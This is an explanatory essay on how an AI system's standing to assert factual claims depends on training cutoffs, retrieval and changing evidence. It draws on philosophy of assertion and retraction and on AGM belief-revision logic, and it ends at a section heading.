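# How an AI System's Right to Assert a Claim Should Change as Public Evidence Accumulates

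## What an AI system's claims rest on and how that evidence changes

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast body of existing text well. Chatbots and research assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who runs a ministry, whether a drug helps after a heart attack, or what refund a contract allows. The reply is often an assertion, which is a statement put forward as true rather than as a guess, a hedged opinion or a report of what others say. The system's right to assert a claim, meaning its standing to state the claim flatly, depends on the evidence available when it answers. The evidence keeps changing after the developer finishes the model and after the user reads the answer.

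### Stored knowledge and retrieval

An AI system's answer can draw on two sources, stored knowledge and retrieved documents. Stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model can answer from its trained weights (also called parameters) alone. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, writes an answer from stored knowledge alone as *a* = *f*(*q*), where *q* is the question and *f* the model. With retrieval, the answer is *a* = *f*(*q*, *C*), where *C* is the set of documents the search returned. The benchmark also runs *f*(*q*, *D*), in which the model is given exactly the right documents *D*, to distinguish search errors from reading errors.

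*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes the standard retrieval arrangement. An embedding model turns each passage in the document collection into a list of numbers in advance, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and an index stores the lists. When a question arrives, the system encodes it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input beside the question. Web search in a chatbot does the same job with a search engine in place of the private index. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one commercial model, lists web search among the tools the model supports and gives its knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. Searching doesn't change that date because it doesn't change the model's weights.

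A model's weights stay as they were because developers do not alter a model once it is in service. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states as policy that it does not update an existing model's weights and that any new version ships under a new identifier. A user who corrects a chatbot does not change its weights either. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that this is partly a protection, since hostile users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users could in time erase its original training. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent models' knowledge is, adds that retraining a large model is impractical to do often and that new data can damage what the model could do before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A new correction therefore cannot enter the weights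 until the next model is trained.

An outdated answer does not prove that the newer evidence came too late for training. Training text includes old pages alongside new ones, and a model sometimes gives the older fact even when it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four models gave an outdated answer even though the newer fact could be elicited from the same weights. Putting a date in front of the question produced the newer answer in 61–81% of those cases.

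The weights also lack references. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that a model stores what it has learned implicitly, which makes the knowledge hard to update or trace to a source. When a journal retracts a paper, a scholar can check her notes to see which of her claims cited it, but there is usually no such record for claims that come from a model's weights.

Retrieval partly solves this problem. A retrieved document can be newer than the model's weights, and it comes with a source that readers can check. It can also contradict the answer stored in the weights, which *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) describes as often unavoidable, and the document is not guaranteed to be more accurate. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, study genuine documents that were correct when written but have since gone out of date.

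Developers can also supply information through a system prompt, which is text they place at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes it as a way to give Claude current information, for instance about the company's own products. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that the company suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May, so unless it searches, anything it asserts about these events rests on that one paragraph. The prompt tells the model that it knows about them "only from this notice" and that things may have developed since.

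### Four dates

Much confusion about whether an answer is "current" comes from running together four dates:

- the event date, when something happened or began to hold;
- the publication date, when evidence of it became public;
- the cutoff, when the model's training data ends;
- the question date, when the user asks.

A model's stored knowledge can reflect a piece of evidence only if it was published before the model's cutoff, and retrieval can find it only if it was published before the date of the question. Neither condition depends on when the event happened, so the event date is a poor guide to what a model can answer.

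An event can become public knowledge long after it happens. Pęzik and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news reported the answer. One of their examples, dated January 2022, asks what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 British census. A model whose data ended in December 2021 could not have learned the answer, though the event was a century old. For a question such as whether a drug works, we can date the evidence but hardly any event, because the drug either helped or failed to help all along.

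Whether a piece of evidence falls after the cutoff depends on the model, because cutoffs differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's release date as 1 September 2026 and its cutoff as June 2026. The same page lists January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without search, Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5 would have answered the same question that day from records that ended sixteen months apart. By November 2026, Anthropic listed June 2026 for all four models in its newest line-up. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests models on puzzles that people posted online. Its 254 puzzles from May and June 2026 postdate the training data of six of the nine models tested and overlap the cutoffs of the other three.

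These are all stated cutoffs, the dates that developers give. A model's effective cutoff on a subject is the date up to which its answers are current. Audits have often found it to be earlier than the stated cutoff, sometimes by many months. Developers acknowledge some of this difference. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data through July 2025 but was most reliable only through January of that year. A rough date can still be useful. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a detector for outdated facts and treats the cutoff as a range. When the range extended a year either side of the stated date, about 71% of the training facts still had an unambiguous label.

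A model has no clock, so it has to infer the question date unless someone states it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the present when nobody tells them. They gave each model the opening "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded whether the most likely next word was a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "is" or "will". The model's implied present is the year at which the most likely word stops being a past form. Across 13 models that had not yet gone through chat training, it was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. Chat-trained models that were asked the year also answered within a year of the end of their data.

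Supplying the date in the prompt changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of 351 trials with different target years, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. The 13 models had at most 20 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems. They do give a reason to doubt that including today's date is enough, because a system may state the year correctly and still write about last spring as if it were in the future.

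One of Pęzik and colleagues' trials involves all four dates. In February 2024 the European Union set and published a new limit for lead in workers' blood, 15 micrograms per decilitre. The stated cutoff of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, is December 2023. Later the experimenters asked the model indirectly whether that level in manufacturing workers called for intervention, and nothing in the wording marked the question as one about recent events. The model's answer relied on older American standards with higher, less protective thresholds, and expressed no uncertainty. Pęzik and colleagues warn that systems with search can fail in the same way, by failing to detect that a question depends on time.

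Rules and guidance also have a validity interval, the period during which they hold. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, build a search method around it. They distinguish the time when someone asks a question from the time the question is about, and the time when a document became available from the period its clauses cover. For example, a university might change its graduation rules but keep the old ones for students who enrolled before 2021. Choosing the newest document would give those students a wrong answer. Ahmed and colleagues also treat publication date and applicability as different kinds of information about a source.

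### Three kinds of change

An answer that was true when the system gave it can become false because the world changes, as when a country inaugurates a new president. The software developer Simon Willison, who tracks Anthropic's published prompts, noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president. Without that line, the model would answer that he was not, because its data ended too early and also contained the correct information that Trump had falsely claimed to win in 2020. The line disappeared for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. Law can change in the same way. For four decades American courts deferred to federal agencies under a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

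Sometimes new evidence arrives about a world that has stayed the same, as when a trial finds that a standard treatment does not help. Ahmed and colleagues cite the recommendation of routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally. Medical bodies later withdrew or narrowed it, though the patients' physiology had not changed. If the newer evidence is right, the claim that these patients benefit was false from the start, although doctors may have had good grounds for making it. Logicians use "update" for changing beliefs to match a changed world and "revision" for changing beliefs about a world that has stayed the same.

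A single announcement can change one fact and provide new evidence about another. When guidelines stop recommending beta-blockers for a group of patients, it is no longer true that guidelines recommend them, but the drugs' effect on those patients has not changed. A system that has asserted both that guidelines recommend beta-blockers and that the drugs help these patients needs to put a date on the recommendation and reconsider the claim of benefit.

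A claim can also lose support when a journal retracts a paper, publicly notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. Suppose that a single trial is the only reason to think a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the journal retracts it because the data are unreliable. Nobody then knows whether the supplement works, just as before the trial, but nobody has shown that it is useless. If five sound trials remain, the claim is almost as well supported as before. A retraction can also come with a reanalysis that contradicts the claim, in which case the evidence against the claim is the reanalysis rather than the retraction.

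These changes can look alike to an AI system because each may arrive as a recent document that conflicts with the stored answer. Always accepting the newest document would work well for the new president, but it would work for the new trial only if the trial were strong enough to outweigh the earlier evidence. With the retraction, the system could mistake "we no longer have evidence that this works" for "this does not work".

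### Four responses and two questions

When the record changes, a system can repeat its claim without qualification. It can qualify the claim by dating it ("as of May 2026") or weakening it ("one small trial suggests"). It can also withdraw the claim without replacing it, or assert the opposite, which for a claim about who is president means naming the successor.

Asserting the opposite of a claim requires the most evidence, because it takes evidence that the claim is false. The inauguration provides such evidence, and a decisive trial may. A retraction alone does not, so the system can repeat, qualify or withdraw the claim, depending on what other support remains. A system that cannot check for other support, as is usually true of a model answering from its weights, has a weak case for simply repeating the claim.

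Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5, which apply to some chats with web search off, tell the model to qualify claims that may be outdated. When asked who holds an office, for example, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, say that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search. If a user mentions a later event that the model cannot check, it should neither confirm nor deny it. This guards against treating an event's absence from the training data as evidence that it never happened. The model should also mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, which is sensible because a warning on every sentence would not help users decide which ones to check. The instructions show what Anthropic asks for, but not how often the model complies.

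Deciding what the system should say now doesn't settle what to do about an answer it has already given. After an inauguration, the system should name the new president, but last year's reply can stand as long as it carries a date. If a decisive trial contradicts last year's reply, that reply was wrong when the user read it, and someone may still be acting on it. After a paper is retracted, other evidence may still support the claim, but an old reply that cited the paper would need a note. Occasionally the system should leave an earlier statement alone even though it conflicts with the present one. In an example from Anthropic's prompt, users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so an earlier message that reports a different cutoff may still be accurate.

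A model's frozen weights don't record what the system told anyone, so correcting an old answer requires storage outside the model. It is useful to store each answer as a verdict, meaning the system's recorded answer to a question of fact at a given date, and to correct it by supersession, which replaces one version with a later one and keeps a link between them. Anthropic's page for the Opus 5 prompt is a modest example of dated versions. It shows the text of 9 November 2026 above that of 30 October, so a reader can see that Fable 5.1 was the current model of its line in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Ahmed and colleagues manage their collection of reversed guidance similarly. If a recommendation changes again, they add the new source and its effective date in a later version and keep the version they tested. An ordinary chat gives the user no such record, and someone who pasted an answer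 into a memo in March will not be notified if the answer has changed by June.

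## Philosophical theory: when a speaker may assert and when it must take a claim back

Whether anyone owes a correction to the user who pasted an outdated answer into a memo depends partly on what the speaker committed to by giving that answer. Philosophers treat this as a question about speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering and asserting. They ask what entitles a speaker to assert a claim and what later obliges the speaker to take it back. Most of their work concerns people, and they disagree about whether it applies to chatbots at all.

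### Rules for making an assertion

Most proposed rules have the form "assert a claim only if ...". Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, a review of the experimental evidence, list four main ways to finish the sentence:

- you know it (the knowledge rule, which Timothy Williamson defends);
- it is true (the truth rule);
- it is reasonable for you to believe it (the reasonable-belief rule, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend);
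- you believe it (the belief rule).

In Lackey's version, a speaker may assert a claim if it would be reasonable for them to believe it, so a teacher may assert what the evidence supports without personally believing it. This makes her rule the easiest to adapt to a machine that may not have beliefs.

Williamson's best-known argument for the knowledge rule uses a lottery. Miriam holds one ticket in a fair lottery of 2,000, so before the draw, anyone who knows the set-up can be 99.95% sure that she will lose. Most of us are less sure of the train times we give to strangers. Even so, it seems inappropriate to tell her flatly "your ticket will lose" on those odds alone, and it would still seem so if there were two million tickets. Williamson explains this by saying that the speaker does not know that the ticket will lose. If he is right, high probability alone never justifies a flat assertion,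 and a system that asserts whatever passes some probability threshold is following the wrong kind of rule.

*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2021) argues that speakers should say what they believe, and that belief itself takes little evidence because speakers trade accuracy against being informative. The paper rejects the view that asserting something requires knowing it, although that would naturally explain why "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" sounds absurd while "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" sounds fine. Its reason is that people often assert things on much weaker grounds. When Miriam announces that she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement, a friend can reasonably answer "You're not going to win the lottery!" A host with 98 acceptances can say that 98 guests are coming to the gala, although if each has an independent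 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that all 98 come is only about 37%. A game-show contestant who has just admitted not knowing when the Seven Years' War began may go on to say that it began in 1760.

One reply is that the contestant is guessing, the friend is predicting, and neither is asserting. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some sense, which makes them hard to separate from assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that anyone who separates them needs a test for assertion other than the strictness of its rule, because otherwise "assertion has a strict rule" is true only by definition. This seems right as a point about theory, but it gives a chatbot only limited freedom, because they also hold that standards vary with context and are low where everyone knows that little certainty is available.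 A user's question about whether two medicines are safe together does not create such a context.

### A well-supported claim that turns out to be false

Suppose that in 2015 a doctor told a heart-attack patient, without hedging, that beta-blockers would help her, and that the guidelines agreed. Suppose also that later trials are correct in finding that the drugs do nothing for patients like her. The doctor broke the truth rule, and also the knowledge rule, because nobody can know something false. He followed the reasonable-belief rule and the belief rule, and Mandelkern and Dorst's view would also permit his assertion.

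The rules divide differently over the supplement whose only supporting trial a journal retracts. After the retraction, it is no longer reasonable to believe that the supplement works, so the reasonable-belief rule no longer permits the claim. The knowledge rule doesn't permit it either, even if the supplement does work. Under the truth rule the retraction changes nothing, because it doesn't affect whether the supplement works. But a speaker can check the truth only through evidence, so in practice even someone who accepts the truth rule has to stop asserting the claim. A right to assert that changes with the public evidence therefore fits either the knowledge rule or the reasonable-belief rule, though these two disagree about the doctor.

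Williamson replies that the doctor broke the rule but has an excuse, like someone who promised to collect a friend from the airport but whose car broke down on the way. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In an early experiment that Kneer and Marsili describe, John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which seemed to support the knowledge rule. But later researchers pointed out that Maria knew her inventory contained some mistakes, and that many participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve her aims rather than what she was allowed to say, which was the intended question. When Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann reworded the story to fix these problems, most participants thought the false but well-supported claim permissible.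 Participants could also say that Maria had broken a rule inadvertently, as the excuse theory predicts they would, but almost nobody did.

A study of reputations supports the same conclusion. Speakers lost some credibility when they confidently said something true on poor evidence, but not when they confidently said something false on good evidence. Together, the experiments favour the reasonable-belief rule as the one people apply to each other. However, they used short stories about watches and yoghurt, and they cannot settle whether a system that answers millions of people should meet a stricter standard.

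### MacFarlane's separate rule for taking claims back

A rule for when a speaker may assert a claim does not cover what happens when the claim fails. *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction* (Santos, 2017) sets out John MacFarlane's two rules for assertion, one for making claims and one for taking them back. The first permits a speaker to assert *p* in context *c*₁ only if *p* is true as used in *c*₁ and assessed from *c*₁. The second, the Retraction Rule, requires a speaker who is now in context *c*₂ to take back an assertion of *p* made in *c*₁ if *p* is not true as used in *c*₁ and assessed from *c*₂.

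The two contexts matter because MacFarlane thinks the truth of some claims depends on who assesses them. In his example, ten-year-old Joey says fish sticks are tasty, and by his own taste they are. At twenty he dislikes them. The Retraction Rule now requires him to take the claim back, even though he broke no rule in making it. MacFarlane distinguishes being wrong *in* claiming something, because the claim was false, from being wrong *to* claim it, because one should not have made the claim.

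Whether a claim about a drug's effect is true does not depend on the assessor's context. If the claim is false today, it was false in 2015, so by MacFarlane's first rule the doctor was already at fault. His distinction is still useful if we pair the reasonable-belief rule for making claims with a duty to withdraw those that prove false. The doctor was then permitted to make the claim in 2015 because of the evidence available at the time, but had a duty to withdraw it once he learned of the trials. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that such a duty is part of what assertion is.

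### Do ordinary speakers think withdrawal is required?

Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin ran an experiment with 159 participants in the United States, and later experiments build on it. Participants read a story in which Sally and George discuss whether Joe is in Boston. Sally concludes from her information that there is no way to know for sure. In one version she then says "Joe might be in Boston", and in the other "Joe is in Boston". An email then arrives showing that Joe is in Berkeley. Each participant rated their agreement, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), with either the statement that what Sally said was false or the statement that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. For the "might" version, agreement averaged about 3 for "false" and about 5.5 for "appropriate". Evidently, people can think it appropriate to take back a claim that they do not think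 is false.

MacFarlane's rule says "required", however, and "appropriate" is weaker. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, repeated the experiment with the stronger word. Her 203 American participants tended to disagree that Sally was required to take back the "might" claim, with a mean of 3.26. She then gave 334 Spanish speakers, mainly university students and academics, a version set in Barcelona. This time she asked about falsity, appropriateness and obligation, with each participant answering one question about one version. The means were:

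| Statement | "José is in Barcelona" | "José might be in Barcelona" |
|---|---|---|
| What Sara said is false | 6.19 | 2.17 |
| It is appropriate for her to take it back | 5.89 | 4.43 |
| She is obliged to take it back | 5.42 | 2.91 |

Markus Kneer independently found the same gap for "might" claims, with ratings of 5.75 for "appropriate" and 3.41 for "required". He also gave participants a story about a man who had made a claim about fish sticks as a child, and they denied that he has to take it back as an adult. MacFarlane's rule therefore fits ordinary speakers' judgments poorly on the claims he designed it for.

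Plain factual claims matter more for an AI system, but the results for them are less clear. The Spanish speakers tended to agree that Sara is obliged to take back "José is in Barcelona". The Americans agreed more strongly that Sally's plain claim was false than that she had to take it back. Marques had not expected this difference and does not try to explain it. Kneer and Marsili conclude that speakers are not required to take back a claim just because it is false, but they base this mostly on claims about taste and "might" claims, and the Spanish speakers' responses to the plain claim count against it.

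The story is also of limited use for understanding well-supported claims, because Sally says flatly that Joe is in Boston just after concluding that she cannot know where he is. Participants who think she must take the claim back may be reacting to the fact that she should not have made it. These studies did not ask people about a speaker like the doctor, who had good evidence for a claim and learned years later that it was false.

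The results suggest that hedging reduces a speaker's later obligations. "José might be in Barcelona" was true given what Sara knew, and she had little to take back. A chatbot that says a drug might help is in a similar position, although a user who bought the drug would still want to hear about the trial.

### Truth as success

Kneer and Marsili think that truth is the aim of assertion, as a goal is the aim of a penalty kick in football, even if false assertions can be permissible. A player who misses has failed without breaking a rule, and so has the doctor. On this view, the rules of assertion require behaviour that makes false assertions less likely but do not forbid them as such, much as traffic regulations deal with accidents. They add that withdrawing a false assertion is appropriate, because it missed its aim, but not required, because the speaker broke no rule.

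That last step is doubtful because it assumes that a duty to withdraw a claim can arise only from an earlier breach. Many duties arise without one. A carmaker whose brakes passed every test still has to recall the cars when the brakes prove faulty, because people are driving them. Likewise, the doctor's patient may still be taking the pills. If the speaker has a duty to withdraw, it arises because someone is relying on the claim and the speaker has learned something that person does not know.

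### What withdrawal undoes

Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* describes what people do when they take something back. An assertion commits the speaker to having reasons for the claim. It also entitles hearers to ask for those reasons, criticise the speaker if the reasons are weak, and repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. Withdrawal ends the commitment and the entitlements only from that moment on, so a colleague who repeated the claim last month was entitled to do so. Withdrawal also does not undo the claim's effects, so a hearer who was angered by it may stay angry.

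This account helps with retracted papers, which a rule about falsity leaves out. If the commitment is to have reasons, a speaker who relied on a single trial can no longer meet it once the journal retracts the trial, whether or not the claim is true. The speaker has to find other support, withdraw the claim, or do what Caponetto calls amending, which changes the strength of a speech act without cancelling it. Her example strengthens a guess into an assertion, whereas a speaker responding to a retracted paper would weaken "this works" to "this may work".

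She also holds that speakers can take back only their own speech acts. When a journal retracts a paper, it takes back its act of publishing, and the authors remain committed to their claims until they withdraw them. By the same reasoning, a journal's notice does not withdraw a chatbot's summary of the paper. She also requires that a withdrawal reach the relevant audience and that the audience recognise it as a withdrawal. A philosopher cannot take back a published claim by chatting to a friend in a bar. Similarly, a chatbot would not take back an answer to one person by correcting it in a conversation with somebody else.

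Taking back a claim means accepting responsibility for having made it, which is different from admitting fault. Suppose Tom promises to come to dinner and you tell your guests that he is coming. When his car breaks down, you take back what you said, but nobody can blame you for having said it.

A speaker does not retract a claim by silently ceasing to stand by it. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Shannon says Albert will arrive in fifteen minutes, then learns by text that he has been held up and tells no one. When someone asks an hour later, she says breezily that he texted. She had stopped standing by her claim, but everyone else was still entitled to rely on it, and they will trust her less next time. Simply asserting the opposite leaves the speaker with two inconsistent assertions, and the hearer has to work out which one still holds.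 Saying "I take that back, he isn't coming" avoids the contradiction because it cancels the earlier claim before replacing it.

Bussière-Caraes and colleagues also ask what happens to things people said between a claim and its withdrawal. In their example, Shannon says that it is raining and that Albert should take an umbrella. Albert fetches one and remarks that it is blue. Shannon then looks out of the window and takes back her claim that it is raining. The conversation cannot simply return to where it stood before she spoke, because that would also delete the information that the umbrella is blue. In the paper's model, the participants go back to the point before the withdrawn claim and replay everything that followed, keeping whatever does not depend on that claim. If Shannon had concluded from the rain that the match was off, that conclusion would go too. The record that she made the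 claim stays. A system that silently overwrites an old answer is therefore not withdrawing it, because the user can no longer see what to reconsider.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

All of this assumes a speaker who can hold a commitment. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being an asserter. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. If developers then train it to be correct, its outputs may acquire a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes a passage in which they consider what sanctions might require: that others track the asserter's credibility,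 that the asserter is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Users can mark an answer as wrong, and developers can feed the rating back into training, but losing credibility isn't bad for a system that has no interests of its own.

Without that last element, any mechanism by which lost credibility changes later behaviour would count, and some chatbots would qualify. Even then, they would fit only loosely, because a complaint can affect the next model but not the one that gave the answer.

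Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong considerations both for and against the view that chatbots can assert. They reject fictionalism, which treats a chatbot's assertions as a kind of make-believe, and the view that a chatbot speaks only as somebody's proxy. Drawing on how assertion develops, they propose an intermediate category for chatbots, proto-assertion. Presumably a proto-asserter's commitments would be partial, as a small child's are, and someone else would have to make some of the corrections.

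The proxy view has several defenders, including Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who hold that these systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and that people and companies bear the ultimate responsibility. Löhr agrees for some cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But he thinks the view fails for most of what a chatbot says. If a future Alexa wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, he thinks resenting Amazon would be misplaced, because the device was still learning when Amazon sold it, and Amazon could neither control nor predict that statement. Yet an assertion creates an obligation to a particular hearer, and here nobody seems to have that obligation. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He would prefer to close it by widening our idea of responsibility to cover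 some chatbots. The other option he sees is to accept that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

Löhr's argument against the company relies heavily on the device that keeps learning in the user's home. Today's commercial models mostly do not learn this way. A developer that publishes a training cutoff cannot predict each sentence its model will produce, but it can predict very well that answers about recent medicine will go out of date, and only the developer can do much about it. For outdated answers, at least, the proxy view looks stronger than Löhr allows.

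### What "I was wrong" does, and who has to say it

Chatbots readily apologise when users correct them. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that these apologies can only be rote and cannot do an apology's central work, because chatbots lack capacities that an agent needs in order to apologise. "I was wrong" may still count as a withdrawal. On Caponetto's account, an insincere withdrawal is defective but still cancels the commitment, and no admission of fault is necessary. The more serious obstacle is that a chatbot can withdraw an assertion only if it made one. If its first answer was not an assertion, "I was wrong" has nothing to cancel, though it may still be useful as a warning.

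Consistency is a further difficulty, because a chatbot can tell one user that it was wrong and give the next user the same wrong answer a minute later. Caponetto discusses a similar human case from Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg, in which a technology executive takes back the claim that women make poor programmers but goes on hiring only men. Kukla and Steinberg say that the withdrawal fails. Caponetto replies that it stands, because reporters can no longer demand his evidence for the claim, but that his stated reason for withdrawing it was insincere. Her reading suits the chatbot better, because the first user does lose the licence to repeat the answer, even though the chatbot then gives that licence to the second user.

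The views differ most over who must withdraw a claim. If the provider speaks through the chatbot, the provider must withdraw it, and can do so. An organisation can take back through one spokesperson what it said through another. In 2018, for example, Amnesty International withdrew an award it had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, in a letter from a secretary general who had not been in office when the award was given. Similarly, a newer model or a notice from the company could withdraw what a discontinued model said, provided the withdrawal reached the people who had read the original claim. If the chatbot makes assertions in its own right, only the chatbot can withdraw them, and it is unclear whether its successor counts as the same speaker. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the model has made no assertion of its own, so any duty to withdraw falls on a person who used it to make one.

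The memo is the easy case because the user who pasted the answer into it under her own name asserted the claim, whether or not the chatbot did. If the claim proves false, she is the one who must take it back.

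## Logical theory: how to give up a belief without losing too much

When the user withdraws the claim in her memo, she also has to decide which other conclusions to give up. If she used the chatbot's answer to plan a budget, only some of her other conclusions depend on it. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues would have her keep the rest, but she still has to work out which those are. Logicians have studied this problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s. Their standard theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

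### Three ways to change a set of beliefs

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything that follows logically from its members. Logicians call *K* a belief set and write this condition as *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*A*) is the set of all logical consequences of *A*. Nobody draws every conclusion from what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that *K* contains what the agent is committed to believing, not only what it has thought of. This interpretation suits assertion well, because a speaker who says that all five trials were randomised is also committed to the claim that the third one was.

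A sentence is either in the set or not, so AGM has no degrees of belief. It has three operations:

- Expansion adds *p* and removes nothing: *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* along with enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the subject with a small database:

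- All European swans are white.
- The bird caught in the trap is a swan.
- The bird caught in the trap comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is part of Europe.

It follows that the bird is white. Suppose the database's owner learns that the bird weighs nine kilos. This conflicts with nothing in the database, so she expands it by adding the weight and keeping all four sentences.

Suppose a colleague questions the bird's colour, and the owner decides to leave the question open until somebody looks. She needs a contraction. If she deletes only "the bird is white", the four sentences still imply it, so she has to drop at least one of them. Dropping any one of the four is enough.

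Then somebody looks and sees that the bird is black. The owner now has to revise her beliefs by dropping one of the four sentences, as before, and adding that the bird is not white. She can consistently drop the generalisation about swans and believe the bird is a black Swedish swan, or drop the claim that it is a swan and believe it is a black Swedish bird of some other kind.

This example follows the Levi identity, which defines revision as contraction followed by expansion:

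*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here ¬*p* means "not *p*". To accept that the bird is not white, the owner first stops believing that it is white and then adds the new sentence. The Harper identity goes the other way and defines contraction by means of revision:

*K* ÷ *p* = *K* ∩ (*K* ∗ ¬*p*)

When an agent merely stops believing *p*, it keeps the beliefs that it holds now and would still hold after learning that *p* is false. The owner therefore keeps neither "white", which is only in the present beliefs, nor "not white", which is only in the revised ones. Contraction corresponds to withdrawing a claim, and revision to asserting the opposite. The Levi identity shows that asserting the opposite takes more evidence because the speaker needs a reason to add ¬*p* after giving up *p*.

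### The rules for revision

Many operations fit these descriptions. AGM narrows them down with postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. Six are basic, and the last two in the table are supplementary.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The agent still accepts whatever follows from its beliefs. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The agent accepts the new information. |
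| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new information and what follows from them together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent drops nothing. |
| Consistency | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *p* | The agent contradicts itself only if the new information does. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Wording makes no difference. |
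| Superexpansion | *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* | Learning *p* and *q* together gives the agent nothing that it would not get by revising by *p* and then adding *q*. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬*q* ∉ *K* ∗ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) | If *q* fits what the agent believes after learning *p*, learning both together gives it everything that the two steps would. |

Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that Inclusion and Vacuity are the special cases of the supplementary postulates where *p* is a trivial truth.

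These postulates do not determine which sentence about the swan the owner should drop. AGM's construction, partial meet contraction, starts from the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply the unwanted sentence. The agent selects the best of these subsets and keeps what they have in common. If we consider only the four sentences as written, each of the largest subsets leaves out one of them. Suppose the owner thinks that dropping the generalisation and dropping the bird's species are tied as the best options. She then keeps only the beliefs that the bird comes from Sweden and that Sweden is in Europe.

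The agent can base this choice on epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent would lose by giving them up. It gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* must be at least as entrenched as *p*, because the agent cannot give up *q* and consistently keep *p*. When the agent gives up *p*, it keeps another belief *q* if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*, which roughly means that the agent has grounds for *q* that do not depend on *p*.

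Gärdenfors suggested that laws of nature should usually rank above single facts when we choose which beliefs to keep, because laws explain more. That would be bad advice for someone holding a black swan, since she would keep believing that all swans are white and doubt that the bird is a swan. The ranking has to come from somewhere else, but Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

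### When the new information contradicts nothing

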